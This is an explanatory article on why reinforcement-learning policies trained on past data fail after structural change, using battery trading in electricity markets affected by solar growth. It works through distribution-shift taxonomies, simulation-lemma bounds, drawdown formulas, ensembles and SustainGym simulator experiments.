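# How learned policies fail when the world changes in ways their training data never showed, with electricity markets as the main case

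## Learned policies, structural change and electricity markets

A learned policy is a rule, trained on data, that maps an agent's observations to its actions. Researchers have trained such policies to bid batteries into power markets, charge electric cars, run gas turbines and heat buildings. The training data come from the past, but the policy acts later, when the world may work differently. A structural change is a lasting change in how the environment produces outcomes. Conditions are out-of-distribution when their probability distribution differs from that of the training data, and good training results do not guarantee how a policy will behave in them.

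Electricity markets are a useful case because their structural change is large, well measured and still going on. Wind and solar power have altered which hours of the day are cheap, and a trading policy fitted to older prices does not reflect this change. One claim in this field is that single-policy agents, which have one trained policy and no fallback, suffer catastrophic drawdowns (deep falls from their best cumulative result) as renewable penetration (the share of electricity supplied by wind and solar) rises.

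### One battery, one decision an hour

A battery that holds one megawatt-hour (MWh) and trades once an hour can illustrate the terms. Its *state* is everything that affects what can happen next, including the stored energy, the hour of the day, the current price and perhaps a demand forecast. The *action* is to buy, sell or wait. The *reward* is the price times the energy traded, with a minus sign for purchases. The *transition probabilities*, usually written p(s′, r | s, a), give the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, given state s and action a. For the battery, part of this is physics, since buying a megawatt-hour fills it. The rest depends on the market price an hour from now, and the owner has no formula for that price.

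A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, part of a battery's policy might be to buy at 3 a.m. if the battery is empty and the price is below €45. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less: R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. Future rewards matter because charging normally costs money immediately and pays off only if the price is higher later. Every decision to charge therefore relies on an implicit forecast of later prices, which in a learned policy is contained in the fitted parameters.

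*SustainGym*, a 2023 collection of simulated energy tasks by Yeh, Li and colleagues, includes a more detailed research version of the problem. It places an 80 MWh battery on a network with 33 generators and settles the market every five minutes. The agent observes the time, the battery's charge level, its own last bid and delivery, the last price, recent and forecast demand, and carbon emission rates, then submits the prices at which it would charge or discharge. Its reward is trading revenue plus the value of avoided emissions, minus a penalty at the end of the day that encourages it to leave the battery as full as it was in the morning.

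### Training on recorded prices

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions with better returns more likely. Few battery owners would let an untrained policy experiment with real money, so developers often replay recorded prices instead. If the battery is too small to move the price, these records show what any action would have earned, but they contain no prices from markets that did not exist yet.

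Developers split the price record by date. With ten years of prices, they might use the first seven for training, the eighth for validation (choosing among versions of the policy) and the last two for a test that they run once, after making all their choices. If they shuffled the hours first, hours from a Tuesday would go into training and hours from the next day into the test, so the score would measure performance in a market the policy had already been trained on. A chronological split tests the policy as it will be used, on data later than its training data, but only against the changes that happened to occur between the training and test periods.

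A stricter variant is the walk-forward test, in which the developer trains on the past, tests on the period that follows, then moves the window forward and trains again. *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for intraday photovoltaic trading* (Abate, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports one for solar plants in four Danish and Swedish price zones over 2021–2024. During the energy crisis of 2021–2022, a plant that produced more than it had promised could often do better by leaving the surplus for later settlement than by selling it at the going bid. In 2023–2024, prices were negative in up to 5% of hours in the Danish zones, and during those hours an unsold surplus added to the plant's costs. These are two regimes, meaning periods within which the market's statistical behaviour stays roughly the same. A frozen policy, whose parameters are not updated after training, would have kept applying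 the first regime's rule in the second. Abate and colleagues retrained their policy as the window moved.

### Ordinary variation and structural change

A windy week lowers electricity prices. Several years of training data will include windy weeks, and the next one, even a record one, can come from the same underlying process. Building thousands of solar farms changes that process, so that midday, once one of the more expensive parts of the day, becomes the cheapest and stays that way. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction with a toy example in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. Obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule constantly change what the agent sees, but the environment has not shifted. The environment shifts if the obstacles start to move two cells at every step, or at random.

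Real data mix lasting and temporary changes. German solar output reached a record 31.8 terawatt-hours (TWh) in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Slight increase in generation and consumption* (2026), a market review from SMARD, the German network regulator's data platform. The record came partly from a lasting increase in installed solar capacity, which had grown by more than 15 gigawatts (GW) in a year to 103.3 GW, and partly from unusually sunny weather, which was temporary. Onshore wind output fell 12%, largely because the spring of 2025 had been so windy. Nobody could separate these causes using the output figures alone.

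Wibowo and colleagues go on to ask where a change can enter. They write one step of interaction as a product of five factors,

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′),

where o is what the agent observes of the state. A distributional shift, in their definition, requires a change in the mechanism behind at least one factor. The battery examples below are illustrations.

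| Where the change enters | What it governs | Example for the battery |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state, p(s) at the start of an episode | Where the agent begins | Training days start half full, working days start empty |
| Observation, p(o \| s) | How the true state appears to the agent | The charge meter drifts and reads 10% too high |
| Policy implementation, p(a \| s, o) | How fixed parameters turn into actions | A smaller chip rounds the numbers and some actions flip |
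| Transitions, p(s′ \| s, a) | What follows from a state and an action | Afternoon prices no longer rise after a cheap night |
| Reward, p(r \| s, a, s′) | What the agent receives for the same events | A new grid fee on every megawatt-hour bought |

Their definition excludes a problem that other work often calls by the same name. A newly trained policy may steer into states that its data barely covered, which can do a lot of damage even though the environment hasn't changed.

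The taxonomy also classifies changes by when they occur. Wibowo and colleagues call a change between training and deployment "out-of-distribution" and a change during operation "non-stationary". The two can combine, and in electricity markets they usually do. A policy trained on prices up to 2022 and deployed in 2026 starts in a changed market, which keeps changing as developers connect more solar farms every month.

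New wind and solar capacity changes the transition dynamics. The battery stores energy as it did before, and revenue is still price times energy, but the same state (3 a.m., empty battery, €40) now leads to a different afternoon. Yeh and colleagues treat changes in their simulated energy systems this way, including those that follow when companies add or remove power plants. The transition dynamics shift, while the state space, action space and reward function stay the same. This classification depends somewhat on how the designer defines the state. If the designer leaves the price out of the state and counts it as part of the reward, the same solar farms appear as a change in the reward function. If the price is in the state, the inputs at 3 a.m. can look familiar even though what follows them has changed.

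A claim of robustness therefore covers only the kinds of change that were tested. A policy that copes with a noisy meter, for example, may still fail when new solar farms are built. Wibowo and colleagues compared published benchmark results and ran three standard learning algorithms in small grid worlds. The ranking of methods depended on which component changed, and no method came first throughout. None of the earlier studies they mapped had tested a change in observation or in policy implementation.

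### How wind and solar change prices

Most wholesale electricity trades at least twice. The day-ahead market fixes prices and quantities for each period of the next day, and a real-time market settles deviations close to delivery. (Parts of Europe instead use trading during the day and a final imbalance price.) Day-ahead prices therefore depend on forecasts. Germany's highest day-ahead price of 2025, €583.40 per MWh, was for 5 to 6 p.m. on 20 January (SMARD, *Record high for solar generation in each quarter*, 2026). Traders expected about 3.4 gigawatt-hours of wind and solar in that hour. Actual output was about 4.6, but the day-ahead price had already been set. Abate and colleagues estimate that forecast errors cost a 10-megawatt Nordic solar plant roughly €50,000 to €165,000 a year if it commits to its best forecast and absorbs the errors.

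In each period, the market operator in effect ranks the plants from cheapest to most expensive and accepts them in that order until supply meets demand. The last plant needed sets the price for all. Suppose demand is 35 GW, and the plants available are 20 GW of coal at €60 per MWh and 20 GW of gas at €100. Gas sets the price at €100. Solar burns no fuel and costs almost nothing to run, so adding 20 GW of it leaves only 15 GW of demand for the other plants, and coal sets the price at €60. With 40 GW of solar, the other plants are not needed and the price drops to about zero. At sunset the price returns to €100, provided that 35 GW of coal and gas can start in time.

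All this is driven by demand minus wind and solar output, which Germans call residual load and Californians call net load. Solar growth lowers it at midday but changes it little in the evening, so the climb between the two, the evening ramp, gets steeper. Meeting that ramp can also get more expensive. According to SMARD, many German conventional plants now start up only for the evening in summer, and their owners must recover the cost of starting and stopping from a few hours of sales. During the heatwave of 18–30 June 2026, electricity for 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., which traders still call the "peak" product, averaged €88 per MWh, while the "off-peak" product averaged €174.

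Electricity prices fall below zero when generation is high and inflexible and demand is low, typically on summer weekends and public holidays. Some plants cost more to stop than to run at a loss for an hour, and some earn a subsidy on every unit they deliver, so their owners will pay to keep them running. On the afternoon of 1 May 2026, a holiday in most of Europe, skies were almost clear across the continent and prices were exceptionally low in many countries at once. The lowest German price that quarter was −€500.

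*Stromerzeugung im 3. Quartal 2026* (2026), a release by Germany's federal statistics office, Destatis, reports that renewables supplied 65.4% of the electricity fed into the grid from July to September 2026, a record for a third quarter. Wind supplied 28.3% and solar 26.4%, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German renewable power share hits third-quarter high, but coal output also up* (2026). In 2025, the renewable share was 58.8% and day-ahead prices were negative in 573 of 8,760 hours (6.5%), up from 457 hours in 2024, according to the network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur (2026).

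The count has since fallen. SMARD recorded 1,006 quarter-hours with negative prices in the second quarter of 2026, or about 250 hours, down from 1,380 quarter-hours a year earlier. The day-ahead market moved to quarter-hour blocks in October 2025, according to SMARD's *Net export of electricity in the first quarter*. The research institute Fraunhofer ISE reports many hours with prices close to €0 in the first half of 2026, which it attributes to a growing number of plants having a financial incentive to cut their output when the price turns negative.

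California shows a similar turn. Day-ahead prices there were negative in 8.8% of intervals in 2024 and 7.1% in 2025, or about 620 hours, according to the *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026) from the market monitor at California ISO, the state's main grid operator. The real-time figures for 2025 were a little over 8%. The report's headline renewable share, more than 54% of demand, covers the whole western real-time market, not just California, and includes hydropower. Without hydropower the share is a little over a quarter. Negative prices became rarer even though renewable output kept growing, probably partly because of batteries. Across the western market, batteries discharged about 9,100 megawatts on average at the evening peak, up from 5,700 the year before, and their charging made up nearly a tenth of midday demand. A trading policy trained on the years when negative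 prices were spreading may therefore already be out of date, partly because other people's batteries are making the same trade, charging at midday and discharging in the evening.

In the area of the utility Southern California Edison, the 15-minute market price in 2025 averaged $40 per MWh between 3 and 4 a.m., $12 between 1 and 3 p.m. and $48 between 7 and 8 p.m. Before battery losses, a battery that charges in the early afternoon and sells in the evening makes $36 per MWh, while one that follows a rule from an older market, buying at night and selling in the afternoon, loses $28. That loss is close to a worst case because it assumes the policy acts by the clock. A policy that also looks at the current price might decline to sell at $12, hold its charge until evening and come out slightly ahead. How much harm a structural change does therefore depends a good deal on what information the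 policy uses to choose its actions.

### Drawdown and the Sharpe ratio

A loss of $28 is small, but a frozen policy can repeat it every day. Drawdown measures how such losses accumulate, as the fall from the highest cumulative value so far. The maximum drawdown is the largest such fall in a period. Suppose a battery's cumulative profit after each of four days is 30, 10, 40 and 20 thousand euros. The highest value so far is 30, 30, 40 and 40, so the drawdown is 0, 20, 0 and 20, and the maximum drawdown is 20 thousand euros.

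Many authors state drawdown as a percentage of the peak, which depends heavily on whether the peak includes starting capital. This can affect whether a drawdown is called "catastrophic". Measured against cumulative profit alone, the fall from €40,000 to €20,000 is 50%. If the owner's initial capital of €1 million is included, the same fall is from €1,040,000 to €1,020,000, or just under 2%.

The other common measure is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return, usually minus a risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. The four daily results in the example are +30, −20, +30 and −20. Their average is 5 and their standard deviation is 25, so the daily ratio is 0.2 if the risk-free rate is zero. If the two good days came first, the ratio would still be 0.2, because it does not depend on order. But the cumulative profit would run 30, 60, 40, 20, and the maximum drawdown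 would double to 40. Order matters here because a policy tends to repeat the same mistake day after day when it meets a structural change, so its losses come in a row.

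## What theory says about failure and drawdown

A policy that repeats one losing trade every day will build up a deep drawdown. Theory has exact results on why training would produce such a policy and how deep the losses can go before bad luck is no longer a good explanation. Nearly all of these results rest on assumptions that an electricity market only partly meets.

### One history, two rules

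If the one-megawatt-hour battery from the earlier example has a round-trip efficiency of 90%, it delivers 0.9 MWh for every megawatt-hour it buys. In the training years, electricity costs €30 at 3 a.m. and €60 at 1 p.m., so the policy learns to buy at 3 a.m. and sell at 1 p.m. It pays €30 and receives 0.9 × €60 = €54, a profit of €24 a day. Then solar capacity grows, and some of the plants that ran overnight close. The price rises to €55 at 3 a.m. and falls to €10 at 1 p.m. The same trades now cost €55 and bring in €9, so the battery loses €46 a day.

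Both prices appeared in the training data, but at different hours. €55 was an ordinary price at breakfast time, and €10 occurred occasionally before dawn on windy nights. A monitor that only checked whether each price lay within the range of the training data would therefore raise no alarm.

The policy above is a clock rule. Training on the same data could instead have produced a price rule that buys below €35 and sells at €60 or more. On an ordinary day in the training years, both rules make the same trades and earn €24, so a training algorithm can't choose between them by their returns. After the change, the clock rule calls for a sale at €10 at 1 p.m., while the price rule buys. If the evening price is €70, the price rule then sells for €63 and makes €53 a day.

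The price rule does better when solar grows, but the clock rule would do better if a fuel crisis came instead and tripled prices to €90 at night and €180 at 1 p.m. The clock rule would then earn €72 a day, while the price rule would never buy because the price would never fall below €35. Training data with neither change gives no basis for ranking the two rules, so the choice between them depends on whatever else influences training, such as the inputs the designer supplied, the form of the network and its random starting parameters.

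Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) formalise this argument in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They ask how well an outside observer can predict an AI system's choices in a new environment. They assume that the system acts optimally on an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the training environment. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. In the training data, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. The AI is then used on patients who also take a second drug that gives them all good blood pressure.

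Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of causal mechanisms that both reproduce the training data exactly, including how often each outcome occurs with each blood pressure under each treatment. In the first set, once everyone's blood pressure is good, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 0 works for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. The better treatment therefore depends on which set is true, and it is impossible to tell which from the training data.

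They also prove when the data can rule a decision out. The condition is short in the simplest case, where the system observes nothing else about the patient and the treatment does not affect blood pressure. Let p be the share of training cases in which the new condition already held, and let a be the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 among those cases. The data rule out treatment 0 only if

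a · p > 1 − p.

The right-hand side is the share of cases in which the condition did not hold, and for those the observer has to assume the worst. In the example a is 0.5 and p is 0.4, so the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.6. With a at 0.5, the left side exceeds the right only if patients with good blood pressure make up more than two-thirds of the data. Since a cannot exceed 1, the new condition must have held in more than half of the training cases whatever the value of a. By this standard, a few sunny holidays with very low midday prices constrain the answer barely more than having none.

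The standard is strict because it allows every causal model that fits the data. Someone who knows how a market operator ranks power plants can rule out most of these models, and could have predicted that solar farms would lower the midday price. But a policy given only the price record lacks this knowledge, because it comes from outside that record.

### What the simulation lemma guarantees

Underdetermination shows that a policy can be wrong after a change, but not how large the loss will be. The usual tool for bounding that loss is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. For a fixed policy, the lemma bounds the difference in expected discounted return between two environments.

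The environments share the same states and actions, and here also the same rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. From every state, the probabilities of the next state differ by at most ε in total variation, which is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Then

|V_new − V_old| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state a slightly more general form in which the rewards may differ too.

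For a battery that decides once an hour, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of about 100 hours, or four days, and ε = 0.01 means that the transition probabilities have moved by only 1%. The bound on the loss in value is then 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99, and the largest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. A policy worth the full 100 before the change is therefore guaranteed a value of only 1 after it.

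Part of this weakness comes from the proof. The standard argument lets the two environments diverge by a fresh 1% at every step, so after 200 steps it has misplaced 200% of the probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions still overlap. At least 99% of the overlap survives each step, so at least 0.99 to the power t survives t steps, and the overlap can never fall below zero. This gives

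|V_new − V_old| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

or about 49.7 with the same numbers.

No better general bound exists, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this one. An agent sits in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the changed environment, it has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no exit. With γ = 0.99, its value drops from 100 to about 50.3. The loss is much smaller over a shorter horizon. With γ = 0.9, the same 1% change can lower the value by at most 0.83 out of a possible 10.

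A bound of 99 means that the lemma cannot rule out a loss of 99, but it is not a prediction of one. The worst case requires a bad state that the policy can never leave, and a battery that makes a bad trade one day can start again the next. The bound also limits the size of the difference in either direction, so it is equally compatible with a gain.

Total variation is also a crude measure of a price change, because it measures how much probability has moved but not how far. Suppose the battery's two prices were certain, and each fell by one cent. The old and new distributions would not overlap, so total variation would be at its maximum of 1, and even the tight bound would allow a loss of 99 out of 100. Yet the battery's actual profit would rise by a tenth of a cent. To find out what a structural change costs, a designer has to work out how it affects the trades the policy makes.

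### Uncertainty about the environment as hidden state

A policy can also generalize badly because its training data were limited, even when nothing structural has changed. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show this with a game in which an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must name its category. The agent loses one point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or has used 20 steps. They trained a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm, on 10,000 pictures.

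For a picture from the training set, the best policy is to give the right label at once, and the algorithm learned to do that. When it mislabelled a new picture, it repeated the same wrong label until time ran out. Two variants did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first error, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely. All three performed equally well in training, so training did not favour the more cautious behaviour.

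Ghosh and colleagues explain this by treating ignorance as a form of hidden state. An environment whose current state contains everything relevant to the future is a Markov decision process, or MDP. If the agent cannot see all of that state, the problem is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each MDP it might be facing, and training data D turn the prior into a posterior P(M | D). Each episode then begins with a random draw of one environment M from the posterior. That environment stays fixed for the episode, and the agent sees its ordinary state but never learns which M it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP, and prove that a policy's expected return in it equals its expected return at test time:

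J(π) = E[ J_M(π) | D ].

The best policy for this problem usually needs memory, because events earlier in the episode help identify which environment the policy is in.

The battery shows how much memory can be worth. Suppose the market is equally likely to be the old one, where the clock rule earns €24 a day, or the new one, where it loses €46 a day, and the battery will run for 100 days. Using the clock rule throughout loses €1,100 on average (half of €2,400 minus half of €4,600). Leaving the battery idle earns nothing. Trading until the first losing day and then stopping earns €1,177 on average, because the loss in the new market is then only €46. The parameters of this last rule never change, so a frozen policy can still adapt if it keeps a record of recent results and its training rewarded using that record.

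Two further results concern policies that lack such memory. A policy can be optimal in 99% of possible environments and still do worse on average than acting at random, if its loss in the remaining 1% is large enough. The action with the best average reward can also be one that is not optimal in any environment. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, one action has a reward of 1 in environment A and −2 in environment B, another has the reverse, and a third, doing nothing, has a reward of 0 in both. If A and B are equally likely and the agent has no memory, it should do nothing, even though another action would be better in each environment.

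The equation holds only if the true environment is a draw from the prior. If the designer's prior gives no weight to a market full of solar farms, the calculation produces the best policy for a set of markets that excludes that one. The environment must also stay fixed within an episode. A designer could relax this condition by making the date of a possible change part of M, but the prior would then have to cover dates and kinds of change that the history does not contain.

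### Robustness and causal models

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a policy must contain a causal model to cope with many changes. Such a model records which variables influence which, and with what probabilities, so that one can calculate the effect of changing one of them. The battery's policy would need a model of how solar capacity and weather affect the midday price, not just a record that 1 p.m. was usually expensive before solar capacity grew.

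Richens and Everitt show that if an agent has an optimal policy for every change in a large class, someone who could query those policies could reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the agent's payoff. The proof relies on finding the points at which the best decision changes. For example, an optimal agent might have to choose between following the clock rule and leaving the battery idle, knowing only the probability that the market is the new one. It will trade while that probability is below 24/70, or about 34%, and stop above it. An observer who finds this switching point learns the ratio of the €24 gain to the €46 loss. From the switching points for enough mixtures of enough changes, the observer can work out every probability in the model.

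The second theorem covers policies that fall slightly short of the best possible result. The causal model reconstructed from them contains errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may lack some weak causal links. A third theorem shows the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to derive good policies under the same changes.

The result needs several conditions:

- The agent must do well under all *local interventions* and all random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes one variable by a fixed rule that ignores the others, for example by adding 20 GW to installed solar capacity.
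- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so whatever knowledge it needs here it also needs when nobody tells it.
- The best policy must depend on the environment. Otherwise an agent could be robust without any model.
- The agent's decision must not affect the environment that determines its payoff.

The battery violates the last condition because what it buys now determines what it can sell later. Ordinary MDPs fall outside the theorems for the same reason, although Richens and Everitt expect the results to extend to them. A small solar plant that decides how much output to promise for tomorrow is closer to the setting the theorems cover.

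The theorem implies that no policy without a causal model can do well across the whole class of changes. Such a policy can still survive a particular change. The price rule does not model solar farms, yet it keeps working as solar grows, though it fails in a fuel crisis.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) concerns agents that can pursue many new goals in an unchanged environment. They too must have learned how the environment works, but they need less causal knowledge. For instance, they do not need to know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Success at many tasks in one market is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a different market.

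*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average, and its results cover agents that see only part of the state. One result shows that an agent that performs well on a mix of two regimes must keep track of the regime in its memory. For example, suppose an agent must bet on whether the 1 p.m. price will exceed the 3 a.m. price, and the chance is 90% in the old regime and 10% in the new one. If the agent's memory is the same in both, it bets the same way in both and wins half the time over an equal mix of the two. An agent that could tell them apart would win 90% of the time, so the shortfall is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 44%. The result applies only to regimes that appear in the evaluation. Training on the old regime alone doesn't require an agent to track the regime, however good its results are.

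### When a frozen policy carries over

A policy does not need to change if the best response to what it observes has not changed. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) proposes that, for a benchmark to be fair, a single policy should exist that is optimal in every training and test task. The paper shows that a hidden quantity can easily violate this requirement. In a common set of simulated robots, the agent observes the position and speed of each joint. If the designers vary gravity, the best movement varies too, but the positions and speeds at one moment do not reveal how strong gravity is, so no policy that reacts only to them can be optimal in every version. The designers can meet the requirement again by adding gravity to the observations, or by giving the policy a record of its recent movements from which it can infer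 gravity.

Suppose a household has a battery and a tariff that passes on the day-ahead prices, which the supplier publishes the previous afternoon. The cheapest way to run the battery tomorrow depends on those 24 prices, the battery's physical limits and the household's own demand. Solar growth changes the prices but not the best schedule for a given set of prices, so a frozen policy that has learned this relationship accurately will still work. A fitted network may be inaccurate on price patterns unlike those in training, but more computing or more varied examples could correct that. Bidding before prices are known is harder, because the decision includes a forecast, and solar growth makes the old forecast wrong.

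Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) turn a similar condition into a training method in *Invariant Policy Optimization*. They look for a representation of the observations that makes the same rule for choosing actions optimal in every training environment. They reason that such a rule is more likely to reflect the causes of success. Their policies generalized better than those of standard methods in a control problem, grid worlds and a simulated task where a robot opens doors with varying physical properties. The method needs training environments that differ in relevant ways, but a price record from a single regime provides only one environment, in which the clock rule and the price rule are both optimal.

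### From daily losses to drawdown

To see how deep a drawdown should get, suppose that the battery's daily profit varies randomly around an average μ, with standard deviation σ. Cumulative profit then behaves roughly like a Brownian motion with drift, the continuous version of adding a random amount each day. Magdon-Ismail, Atiya and colleagues (2004), in *On the maximum drawdown of a Brownian motion*, worked out the expected maximum drawdown over a period T. For long periods it grows with the logarithm of T if the drift is positive, with the square root of T if it is zero, and in proportion to T if it is negative. Malekpour and Barmish (2013), in *A Drawdown Formula for Stock Trading Via Linear Feedback*, give the formulas with approximations for large T, from which these follow:

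- μ > 0: (σ²/2μ) × [ln(μ²T/2σ²) + 1.96]
- μ = 0: 1.25 σ√T
- μ < 0: |μ|T + σ²/|μ|

When drift is negative, cumulative profit peaks near the start and then falls by |μ| a day on average, so the drawdown is roughly the whole fall. Random variation adds only the constant σ²/|μ|. When drift is zero, cumulative profit is a random walk, which typically moves a distance proportional to the square root of the time.

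*Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Drawdown for Brownian Motion with Positive Drift* (Bermin and Holm, 2025) shows where the logarithm comes from when drift is positive. A deep drawdown requires bad luck to outweigh the upward trend, and in the long run the chance of being more than h below the peak is e^(−h/R), where R = σ²/2μ. A drawdown lasts σ²/2μ² on average, so a long period T can be treated as n independent draws from this distribution, where n is T divided by that average duration. The largest draw is expected to be about R(ln n + 0.58), so each doubling of the period adds 0.69R. Bermin and Holm prove that the true maximum drawdown approaches the same limit.

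We assume the battery's daily profit has a standard deviation of €50. In the old market, R is about €52, a drawdown lasts about two days on average, and the expected maximum drawdown over a year is about €300. The table compares the three cases over longer and shorter periods.

| Average daily profit | Expected maximum drawdown, 100 days | Expected maximum drawdown, 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| +€24 (old market) | €230 | €350 |
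| €0 | €630 | €1,980 |
| −€46 (new market, same trades) | €4,650 | €46,050 |

Suppose the clock rule runs for a year in the old market, earning 365 × €24 = €8,760, and the market then changes overnight. Over the next 100 days the battery loses 100 × €46 = €4,600, or about 53% of the year's gains. If the owner corrects the policy then and the battery goes back to making €24 a day, it needs another 192 days to return to its old peak. If the owner never corrects it, the whole year's gains are gone by day 191 after the change.

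The 52% leaves out the owner's capital, and a large percentage drawdown would not by itself prove that anything had changed. Bermin and Holm describe an asset that resembles a broad American share index, with a drift of 10% a year and a volatility of 20%. Although its behaviour never changes, it has a one-in-ten chance of a drawdown deeper than 52% within ten years.

A drawdown is more informative when compared with what the same policy would suffer in an unchanged market. The battery's €4,600 drawdown is about 15 times the expected maximum for a year, and its losses pass that level within the first week.

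Whether the drift is positive or negative matters more than whether the market's structure has changed. If solar growth had only halved the daily profit to €12, the expected maximum drawdown over a year would have risen from about €300 to €450, and the battery would still have earned €4,380. Such a decline reduces income without causing a catastrophic drawdown. Losses grow in proportion to time only when the policy's trades lose money on average and nobody stops them. A single-policy agent is exposed to this risk because it can't switch to another policy, although its owner can still turn it off.

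Price spikes make extreme days far more common in real trading profits than Brownian motion allows, and good and bad days cluster. The drawdown figures for zero and positive drift are therefore rough and probably too low. The linear growth of drawdown under negative drift is more reliable, because it requires little more than a stable average loss.

### Averaging several policies

An obvious precaution is to split the battery among several policies. Suppose N policies each earn μ a day with standard deviation σ, and that the profits of any two have correlation ρ. An equal split also earns μ a day, with variance

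σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

When drift is positive, the drawdown scale R shrinks by the same factor as the variance. With ten policies and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 0.28, and the battery's expected maximum drawdown over a year falls from about €300 to about €100. With a correlation of 0.9, the expected drawdown falls only to about €275. Adding more policies cannot bring the variance below ρσ².

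Averaging removes some of the random variation in profit but does not change the average profit. If all ten policies lose an average of €46 a day after solar growth, the split also loses an average of €46 a day, or €4,600 over 100 days.

Correlation measured before the change can be badly misleading. Suppose ten versions of the clock rule differ only in small ways, such as whether they buy at 2, 3 or 4 a.m. Their daily results may look almost independent once the owner subtracts the general movement of the market. After solar growth, each version's profit falls by a common €70 a day, from +€24 to −€46, plus an individual deviation with a standard deviation of, say, €20. Averaging even 100 such versions reduces the standard deviation of the individual part to €2 but leaves the €70 loss unchanged. If b is the common error and s is the standard deviation of the individual errors, the expected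 squared error of the average of N versions is b² + s²/N. In the training years b was zero, so no test on those years could have measured it.

Policies trained on the same history will probably share a large error, because they had the same regularities to learn from and no data on what follows solar growth. Nayebi proves an idealized version of this. If two agents both perform almost perfectly on the same set of tasks, and neither remembers more than those tasks require, their memories must encode the same distinctions, up to a relabelling. Both would therefore lack any distinction that the training tasks never rewarded. Real networks usually retain more than the minimum, so they may differ after a change, in ways that training does not control.

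Researchers usually make the policies in a group differ by training each on a different random sample of the data. Ghosh and colleagues did this with four policies on video games, training on 200 levels and testing on new ones. In a maze game, a plain mixture of the four did better than a single policy trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A version that also penalized the policies for disagreeing during training did better still. The new levels came from the same generator as the old ones, so what the samples had in common was useful on the new levels too. But resampling ten years of electricity prices from a period without solar growth can't add examples of solar growth.

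A split does help when its members respond differently to the change itself. If half of the battery follows the clock rule and half follows the price rule, the split earns €24 a day in the old market, the same as either rule alone, so the protection costs nothing. After solar growth, one rule alone would lose €46 a day and the other would earn €53, so the split earns €3.50 a day. The drift is still barely positive, so losses no longer grow in proportion to time. In the fuel crisis, the split earns €36 a day, while the price rule alone would earn nothing.

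Both rules had identical results on the price record, so the record gave no reason to include both. Somebody had to decide that the policies should use different information, or train them on [changes missing from the record](#).

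## Simulator experiments that add renewables after training

A price record covers only the market that existed. In a simulator, a researcher can train a policy, add wind farms, leave everything else unchanged and run the policy again, so any change in the results can be attributed to the wind farms. SustainGym, a collection of simulated energy tasks that Yeh and colleagues released in 2023, includes an early experiment of this kind.

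### A gas plant with and without wind

In one SustainGym task, an agent runs a gas-fired power plant that supplies both electricity and steam. The plant has three gas turbines and one steam turbine, and is based on a real, undisclosed American plant. Every 15 minutes the agent chooses 15 settings. For each gas turbine, it sets the electrical output, the flow of steam recovered from the turbine's heat, and two on-off switches for equipment that cools the turbine or boosts its power. For the steam turbine, it sets the output, the steam flow through the condenser and the number of cooling tower bays in use. The agent observes the time, its previous settings, and current and forecast weather, demand and prices.

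The reward is minus a cost with three parts:

cost = fuel + 2 × (change in turbine output) + 1,000 × (unmet demand + broken operating limits).

The second part adds up how many megawatts each turbine's output has risen or fallen since the last period, because frequent ramping wears out a plant and wastes fuel. The third part penalizes a shortfall of one megawatt as much as 500 megawatts of ramping.

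Yeh and colleagues added 300 MW of wind capacity, about half of the plant's maximum output of 593 MW. The wind farms meet part of the electricity demand, and the plant supplies the rest. Because wind output rises and falls during the day, the plant has to ramp more often.

Researchers trained PPO agents with no wind and with 300 MW of wind, then tested both at 300 MW. In one version a single agent ran the whole plant, and in another four agents ran one turbine each. For each version they tried three learning rates with three random seeds, and kept the model that did best in training. Training and testing used the same 250 days of weather, demand and prices. In both versions, the agents trained without wind did better, even though the agents trained with wind had practised under the test conditions.

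Yeh and colleagues suggest that the windy environment is harder to learn in because it varies more. An agent that trains in calmer conditions may learn more about the plant, which works the same way with or without wind.

Another possible reason is the cost formula, which penalizes a plant for producing too little electricity but not for producing too much. Wind reduces the demand left for the plant, so an agent trained on higher demand would tend to produce too much, which costs only the extra fuel.

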